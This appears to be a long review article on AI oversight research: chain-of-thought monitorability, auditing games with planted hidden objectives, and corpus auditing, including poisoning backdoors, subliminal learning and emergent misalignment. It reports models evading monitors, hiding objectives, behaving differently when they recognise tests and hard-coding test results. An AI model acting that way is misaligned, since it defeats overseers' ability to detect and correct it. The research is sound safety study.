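OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm (quoted in Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). In one respect, this requires less than faithfulness, since a text can omit most of the computation and still reveal the harmful part. But a text can also be accurate in everything it mentions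 and still leave out the one fact a monitor needs.

The best reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful is that hard tasks require it. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do before producing each token. If a problem takes 300 steps, each depending on the last, and the model can do at most 50 per token, it has to write down intermediate results at least five times before it can give the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that current reasoning models use their chains of thought extensively for such serial computation. Following a professor's hint takes far fewer steps, which may be why a model can write out a long calculation and never mention the hint.

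Harder problems don't always produce more informative text, though. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that measured monitorability fell as logic puzzles got larger, and that it was lower on GPQA than on easier science questions from MMLU. The paper suggests that when a problem is too hard for the model to work out reliably, the model may use a hint without clearly writing the steps.

### How training changes what the model writes

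The argument from difficulty also does not establish which words the model will use. Rewarding short reasoning, for example, could preserve the numbers a model needs but remove the remark that explains where they came from. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that such compression can degrade monitorability, as can training directly against a monitor. It also proposes penalising changes in the outputs that follow a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving words private meanings. This penalty substantially restored monitorability in models where the researchers had deliberately degraded it.

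Researchers also measure controllability, which is whether a model can change its reasoning text on request. They might ask it to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model can't easily disguise its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low scores for the leading models. Most were below 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. When told to avoid "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

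On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to account for the whole decline, because OpenAI found that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

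OpenAI says that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside unrelated text, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Wang and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in November 2026, looked for causes by measuring controllability and how well models solve problems without a chain of thought. Models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. In the March study, by contrast, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the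 training rewards, so neither result supports a general rule.

Both measurements are indirect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can alter its text on request may never do so unasked. Wang and colleagues accept this but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Changes in architecture could weaken the argument from difficulty. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. If looping let the model in the earlier example do 300 steps per token instead of 50, it could solve the problem without writing anything down. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

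Such a standard would cost developers money. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation for the same result.

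## Testing whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. A bank could correctly tell an applicant that the model would have approved her loan if she were ten years younger, but she can't act on that. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar problem in medicine. A program may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found in a mammogram, but this doesn't help her decide what to do next.

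To test whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to give people a task and compare their results with and without the explanation. The task might be to judge whether a model's answer is right, find the cause of a fault, or discover a behaviour that someone deliberately hid in the model.

### User studies

Some user studies only ask people what they think of the explanations. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared highlighted words with text written by a language model as ways to explain a system that identifies fake reviews. Participants preferred the text on all six measures, including satisfaction and understandability. These ratings are useful for designing an interface, but they don't measure whether anyone got better at spotting fake reviews.

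People can also become more confident without becoming much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be due to chance.

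*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that a model's answer was right, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers. Participants judged whether answers were correct and rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They rated the model's reasoning traces lowest and justifications generated separately from the answer highest.

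When participants found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answer less. This improved their judgements, but only because most of those answers were wrong. The mix of right and wrong answers can easily distort such a study. Suppose people see 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and accept 70 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. They make 56 + 12 = 68 correct judgements. Now suppose an explanation makes them more trusting, raising both acceptance rates by 20 points. They make 72 + 8 = 80 correct judgements, which looks like a large improvement, but they could have matched it by accepting every answer unread. If only half the answers were right, they would make 65 correct judgements with or without the explanation. Studies should therefore report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

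### How often researchers run such tests

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the period as 2023–2024, though their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do:

| Claim | Share of papers |
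|---|---|
| proposes a new method | 77% |
| shows or discusses a concrete practical effect | 76% |
| tests faithfulness | 56% |
| formally defines what explainability means or should achieve | 11% |
| includes a user study | 11% |
| mainly concerns data attribution | 2% |

The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 percent). Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent. Errors cast much more doubt on the small percentages than on the finding that most papers propose new methods. If the model got 12 percent of answers wrong on every question, it would report user studies in 12 percent of papers even if none contained one. Errors are probably rarer on a question as simple as whether a paper includes a user study, but the check was too small to confirm that.

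The sample also covers more than the methods Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise, which explain a finished model. Gemini classed only about a quarter of the papers as mainly about such methods, and about half as mainly about models built to be interpretable. Only 26 percent of the papers showed applications to language. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

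The 76 percent figure complicates the paper's argument that explanations rarely influence real work. The figure includes any experiment presented as debugging a model, improving its performance or finding a misleading correlation. Researchers can do all of these without involving anyone who will use the explanation, so the figure is consistent with the low number of user studies. But it suggests that many researchers are trying to get practical results.

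In a second survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of the 34 who had used after-the-fact explanation methods, 15 (44.1 percent) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

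Even if these 34 people had been a random sample, the share who did not know how to check quality could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 61 percent. But they were volunteers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, which would inflate the number who said the methods helped. It is less clear how self-selection would affect the 44.1 percent. About 70 percent of respondents worked in academia and only six in industry. Most had used feature attribution, but only four had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey provides little evidence about how engineers at AI companies use the newer tools.

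The paper also claims that practitioners ignore existing quality measures because nobody has shown that they matter in practice. That may be true, but the survey had no question about why people avoided them. It is still worrying that many of these people found explanations helpful without a reliable way to tell whether they were correct, because the user studies suggest that feeling helped is a poor guide.

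### Debugging trials

A debugging trial would compare engineers who use an explanation tool to look for the cause of a fault with engineers who work without one. For large language models, most of the evidence comes instead from case studies of successful repairs, which have no comparison group.

Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four such cases from the research on natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. One was the model that answered English prompts in Russian. In another, a model kept stating a wrong answer although its reasoning had reached the right one, and the tool suggested that the model had memorised a wrong label in training. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause that the tool had revealed.

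The tool may still have saved engineers time by pointing them to the right guess among several plausible ones. But we can't tell from the case studies whether it did, because nobody measured how long the same engineers would have needed without it.

### Planting a behaviour and asking others to find it

When a fault arises naturally, nobody knows its cause for certain, so it is hard to check an investigator's answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular behaviour and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. They call the altered model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game.

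In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that rates answers during post-training, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the exercise, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting which latents were active. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, one model and four teams, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

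In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One version flattered users, another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The simpler method trained them on responses that revealed nothing, and the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised disclosures. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two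 ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

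| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| chat only | 35.5% |
| text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. Prefilling forces the target to begin its reply with chosen words. The helper writes many different prompts for the technique, runs them all and returns the results.

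The best tools used the target model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and whose behavior was hidden with the simpler method. On those models, the five activation tools averaged 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On models whose behavior was hidden with KTO, they scored 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat alone.

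Some methods had clear successes that don't show in the averages. One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. The agent found it in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it found it in 15 runs by prefilling with a helper, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

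The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed a latent labelled with the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent or an experienced engineer might have followed up on the clue. The success rates therefore measure how useful the tools are to Haiku, and may not apply to other agents or to people.

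### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that make the behaviour unusually easy to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this about one of its own models, which the researchers trained to keep a word secret. Internal tools beat the baseline in that study but were less successful than other techniques.

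Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method used to plant a behaviour in a model affects how easily tools can find it. They planted three harmless behaviours, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. How easily the tools found the behaviour still varied widely. Behaviours mixed into the model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, were often among the hardest to find.

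The researchers also trained fresh models on the outputs of models that already had a behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 percent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 percent in models that had learned it directly. A developer who tested a tool on only one kind of model could therefore badly misjudge how well it works.

Tests can also underrate a tool. *Pando* (2026) tests tools on models that follow planted decision rules, such as when to buy a car. It argues that a tool that struggles in this simple setting is unlikely to solve harder, real problems. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged many of the *Pando* models' other abilities. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. One tool, the logit lens, tended to improve most at recovering the planted rule in the models that regained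 the most general ability. Some failures may therefore be due to damage to the model rather than a weakness in the tool.

Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the altered model's parameters with the original's:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the altered one, and q is between 0 and 1. A smaller q preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour. They also planted more realistic faults in medical models, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients.

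Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of planting it, and found that activation-reading tools did not improve predictions. They suggest that the results differ from those on planted behaviour because a word that a model was trained to hide may be active inside the model but absent from the conversation, which makes it stand out. The cause of a natural error is usually already in the prompt, such as a misleading variable name. The tools' output may mention both the name and the error without connecting them. For prompt edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases.

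This is strong evidence against assuming that success on planted behaviours will carry over. It doesn't cover every internal method, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering, which would have come too close to running the experiment the agent had to predict.

### Foundations first, or practical results?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have developed explanation methods before deciding what the methods are for. They want each paper to state what it explains and to whom, make a claim that an experiment could refute, and test the explanation with its intended users. They don't call for a pause in developing methods, and they exempt research that aims mainly at scientific understanding of models.

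*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends the more practical approach of judging work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. The team spent much of 2024 trying to improve the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders. In hindsight, it learned little from these scores because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. It learned more by trying the autoencoders on tasks such as classifying unfamiliar text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found a similar gap between training and use. Natural language autoencoders improved on all the auditing tasks early in training, but long training could make them worse at some.

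The DeepMind team's main example of a practical success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, it misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. This result was useful and didn't require a formal definition of explanation. But steering can also create false signs of misalignment. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment. Such audits therefore need a control, such as steering in an unrelated direction.

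Supporters of the practical approach could point out that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in its improving predictions, while explainability has none. Proxy tasks are meant to supply that measure. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* raises the objection of Goodhart's law, that the harder people optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal. For example, a tool tuned to find planted behaviours might end up detecting traces of narrow training instead. The DeepMind team's safeguard is to ask beforehand whether success on the task would count as progress towards the goal.

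The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want to judge explanations by tasks, and one of the DeepMind team's regrets about sparse autoencoders is that the aim was undefined. The trouble with planted behaviours shows that researchers should define the task and the kind of model before they compare tools. They don't need to agree on a general definition of explanation first.

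People who want to understand neural networks completely disagree more deeply with the DeepMind team. Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that such understanding would make it much easier to work out what is happening inside a model. One commenter on the DeepMind team's essay adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that most progress comes from small, practical steps. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with time, but considers its own approach more promising.

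Basic interpretability research has had some practical benefits. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. That helped model builders, which is different from helping a doctor or a loan applicant understand a particular output.

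## Inspecting a training corpus, and what inspection misses

When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, its developers found the faulty training examples because they had a good idea of what to look for. An assessor who receives a whole corpus usually has no such lead and can't read it all, since reading ten billion documents at one second each would take more than 300 years. Instead, software counts a few properties of every document, or people read a small sample.

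### Counting what a corpus contains

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examines ten corpora of English text, image captions and program code, using software that can count or search across an entire corpus. The corpora total more than 35 terabytes.

Sources are easy to count if a corpus keeps each document's web address, but only five of the ten corpora did. The most common site supplied less than 0.05 percent of the text in C4, a filtered web corpus, while a single archive of scientific papers supplied more than 12 percent of the text in RedPajama. Dates are less reliable because a crawler records when it fetched a page, which may be years after someone wrote it.

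Even a count of document lengths can reveal defects in a corpus. Nearly 1 percent of the documents in the Pile corpus were exactly 8,194 characters long. They were mathematics exercises that had all been cut off at the same point.

Personal data and toxic language are harder to count because the software has to recognise them first. Elazar and colleagues searched for text that looked like an email address or a phone number, and estimated that the English part of mC4, the largest of the corpora, contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. They checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In mC4, 92 percent of the email matches were real, but only 66 percent of the phone matches. In a corpus of image captions, only 7 percent of the phone matches were real. These checks don't show how many addresses the search missed, such as those written as "name at example dot com".

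The measured rate of toxic language depends on the detection method. A trained classifier flagged between 1 and 16.5 percent of documents, depending on the corpus, while matching against a fixed taxonomy flagged between 0.01 and 16.6 percent. A high rate is not necessarily a reason to reject a corpus, as the experiment with 4chan posts showed.

Software can also label the language of each document, but it makes many mistakes with languages that are rare on the web. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers check 205 single-language corpora from five public collections, usually by reading 100 random lines of each. They found no correct sentences in 15 of the corpora. Some of the text was in another language or wasn't language at all.

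In mC4, 92.7 percent of sentences were acceptable when each language was weighted by its size, but only 72.4 percent were when all languages were weighted equally. A developer who looked only at the first figure could easily release a model for dozens of languages without noticing that it had learned some of them from very poor text. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages, so neither figure describes mC4 as a whole, and the corpora have changed since 2021.

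Corpora in widely used languages can have serious problems too. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (August 2026) measured how much spam, pornography and gambling text 11 open Chinese corpora contained. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained a tokenizer on a sample of each corpus. This kind of tokenizer starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so a phrase that spammers repeat thousands of times becomes a single token. A language model then sorted the tokens into categories with the help of web searches. The method doesn't need a list of forbidden words, which helps because spammers' vocabulary changes quickly. Ninety-six percent of the polluted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 corpora.

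The share of polluted tokens ranged from 0.5 percent in WuDao, a curated Chinese corpus, to 83.4 percent in the Chinese part of OSCAR, where most of the polluted tokens were pornographic. In mC4 it was 25.4 percent, mostly gambling. These figures probably exaggerate how bad the worst corpora are, because they cover only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two, while spam consists largely of long fixed phrases. "Pollution" also includes the names of online games and phrases such as "watch online", which appear in respectable articles. The language model misclassified 2.7 percent of tokens in a test, so the differences among the five corpora below 1 percent may not be meaningful.

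Zhang and colleagues also examined the Chinese pages in six snapshots of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many corpora are made. Pollution was 35 percent in 2021, 63 percent in 2023, 35 percent again in 2024 and 80 percent in 2026. With one snapshot per year, it's hard to tell whether the web changed or the crawler visited different sites. Either way, an audit of one year's snapshot doesn't reliably predict how polluted the next year's will be.

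### Estimating how much text is machine-generated

A growing share of web text comes from language models. No detector can reliably tell which pages these are, but a detector with known error rates can still give a good estimate of their share. Suppose it flags a fraction s of machine-generated pages and, by mistake, a fraction f of human-written ones. If the true share of machine-generated pages is p, the share it flags is

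q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f). With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a detector that flags 25 percent of pages implies a true share of 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5 percent. The correction works for the whole collection and not for single pages. In this example, about 15 percent of the flagged pages would have human authors.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this calculation to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They estimated false alarms by running the detectors on pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing text from language models. They had to let the error rates vary with language, type of site and length of text, because one detector caught only 15 percent of machine-generated text in a test on languages other than English.

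By one estimate, about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. The share was 27.5 percent among the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6 percent among the best-connected sites, such as those of the Internet Archive and the European Union.

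For 2019, the same method gives between 0.8 and 4.9 percent, depending on how well connected the sites were. Hardly any pages can have contained such text then, so the method probably still has errors of a few percentage points, which are small compared with the rise to 24 percent. But the estimate covers any page with at least 500 characters of text, and a corpus built from these pages could contain a larger or smaller share, depending on which pages its developers keep.

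### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find because software can compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document and look for hashes that occur more than once. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, and half the captions in the image corpus LAION-2B-en, were exact duplicates. A notice asking visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times in OSCAR. More than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile were also duplicates, but its makers had repeated some sources on purpose.

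Hashing misses copies with small differences, because changing a single character changes the hash. C4 contained no exact duplicates, but it had large groups of pages from a phone directory that differed only in the number.

To find such pages, software first breaks each document into overlapping word sequences. "The hall opens at nine on weekdays" contains five three-word sequences, from "the hall opens" to "nine on weekdays". If "ten" replaces "nine", three of the five change. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

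J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here J is 2/8, or 0.25. Changing one word in the middle of a 300-word text would leave J at 295/301, or 0.98.

Ten billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many to compare. A method called MinHash avoids most of the comparisons. It uses a hash function to give each word sequence an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Each sequence that occurs in either of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number across both. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when the sequence with that number occurs in both, which happens with probability J, the fraction of their distinct sequences that they share.

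One such number says little about a pair of documents, so the software repeats the procedure with many hash functions and sorts the results into b groups of r numbers. It treats two documents as a possible match if all r numbers agree in at least one group. The probability that a given group agrees completely is J^r, the probability that it doesn't is 1 − J^r, and the probability that none of the b groups does is (1 − J^r)^b. So the software finds the pair with probability

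1 − (1 − J^r)^b

The software can look up documents that share a group in an index, so it never has to compare every pair. With r = 8 and b = 14, which takes 112 hash functions, the results are:

| Jaccard similarity | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% |

Increasing r makes matches rarer, and increasing b makes them more common. Developers can choose where the curve is steep, but they can't turn it into a sharp threshold. At these settings, nearly a quarter of pairs with a similarity of 0.75 would go undetected.

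The method's bigger limitation is that it compares only wording. Two articles could explain photosynthesis in the same order, with the same examples and the same mistake, yet share almost no word sequences. This matters most for machine-generated text, because a model can easily express the same content in many ways. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a corpus of 159.6 million synthetic documents on science and mathematics. MinHash found only 1,729 near-duplicates, which the paper takes as confirmation that the content is highly diverse.

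This inference is weak, particularly because the comparison apparently used sequences of 60 units. If the units are words, a 600-word text and a copy that differs in every sixtieth word share no sequences, so J is 0. With three-word sequences, J would be about 0.9. The result shows that the generator rarely repeated long passages word for word, but it might still have written the same lesson many times with small changes in wording.

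### What a sample can rule out

Reading a sample can catch faults that no one has written software to detect, such as bad reasoning. A larger sample can rule out lower fault rates. If a fraction p of documents have some fault, the chance that n random documents contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the largest fault rate compatible with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence.

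For the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, this means a corpus with no correct sentence in 100 lines could still be up to 3 percent usable, which hardly changes the verdict. But if an assessor reads 3,000 documents and finds no fault, the fault rate could still be 0.1 percent, or ten million faulty documents in a corpus of ten billion.

Whether ten million faulty documents matter depends on the fault. Ten million recipes with the wrong oven temperature would do little damage, but a few hundred malicious documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 100 malicious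 documents were too few to plant a simple backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Before this, researchers generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison. In the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Knowing that a corpus is 99.999 percent clean therefore does not rule out this kind of attack.

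A sample of 3,000 documents from a corpus of ten billion has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of including any of the 250 that contain the trigger. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, an assessor would need to read about 120 million documents and recognise it when it appeared. The tokenizer method that Zhang and colleagues used on Chinese corpora wouldn't help much. A 0.25 percent sample would include at least one of the 250 nearly half the time, but the tokenizer picks out only frequent phrases. Searching the whole corpus would find all 250 within hours, but only if the assessor already knew the trigger.

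The backdoor in these experiments only made the model write gibberish. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. In separate experiments with another backdoor, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage because an attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the corpus. That's true in principle, but defenders can use this advantage only if their inspection method can detect so few poisoned documents.

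### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Every document can look harmless, unlike a malicious document, which contains something a reader could object to.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design. They used a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to tell a "teacher" model to love wolves, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded replies containing anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the rest and asked it about its favourite animal.

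In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, 8.9 percent of answers mentioned wolves before the training. Afterwards the figure could exceed 50 percent, depending on how the researchers fine-tuned the student. They used LoRA, which leaves each matrix of parameters W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

Here α sets the strength of the addition, and r, the rank, sets how thin the matrices are. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, a rank of 8 means training only 65,536. The table shows how often the student mentioned wolves when its training examples had included Qwen's default system prompt:

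| LoRA rank | Same system prompt in the test | No system prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 12.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

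Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. The effect is fragile, but it can be very strong under the right conditions. When the system prompt named ChatGPT in both training and testing, up to 97.9 percent of answers mentioned wolves. LoRA may also not explain every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

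*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps explain how numbers can carry a preference by tracing it to one direction in the teacher's activations. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing, students trained on the output picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the direction to a model that had no instruction about the preference, that model's output passed the preference on to students.

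The numbers seem to work only for a student built like the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must start from the same parameters, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect. Paraphrasing would be less likely to do so if the signal were a hidden meaning. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers see the effect most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model.

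An assessor therefore won't learn much about this risk from reading the documents, but can learn a lot from a record of which model wrote them. A trait could pass from that model to the one being trained if the two are related, but the risk is much lower if they aren't. The record also needs to cover how the developers selected the data, because a related method can reportedly produce similar effects by selecting existing texts that a biased model agrees with but didn't write.

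The evidence so far mostly concerns preferences for animals and fine-tuning on a single narrow dataset. Developers are probably most exposed when they use LoRA to adapt an open model on text from another version of the same model, which is a cheap and common way to build an application.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

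The effect of faulty training text depends partly on the request it answers. The same insecure code didn't have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer-security class. An assessor who checked only the code for security holes would have given both datasets the same score.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with different material, including bad medical and financial advice. In a test from 2026, researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. After training on the mixture, a model gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. The researchers then tried several ways of choosing 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model on the rest:

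| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| removed none | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| at random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| estimated influence on the behaviour | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| similarity in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| a probe for the behaviour | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| a language model that read each example | 163 | 0% |

Removing half the risky examples at random reduced the misaligned answers by only about a quarter, so a filter that misses many of the harmful examples can leave most of the misalignment. The activation method left more risky examples than the influence method and still worked better, so the number left isn't the only thing that matters. The zero in the last row comes from about 800 answers, so by the same rule as for sampled documents, the true rate could be as high as 0.4 percent.

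Unlike lists of numbers, advice to put one's savings into a single risky investment looks wrong to anyone who reads it. The language model found 97 percent of the examples of such advice. It is harder to know that the advice matters for a chatbot that will never discuss finance. A search for toxic words or personal data would have missed it, and a reader concerned only with medical questions might have missed it too.

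### Assessing synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, so researchers now study the quality of synthetic data as a separate topic. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available measures into two groups. Quality measures cover whether the data is valid, varied and useful, and whether it resembles what it should. Trustworthiness measures cover faithfulness to sources, safety, robustness, fairness, privacy, provenance, and contamination with benchmark questions.

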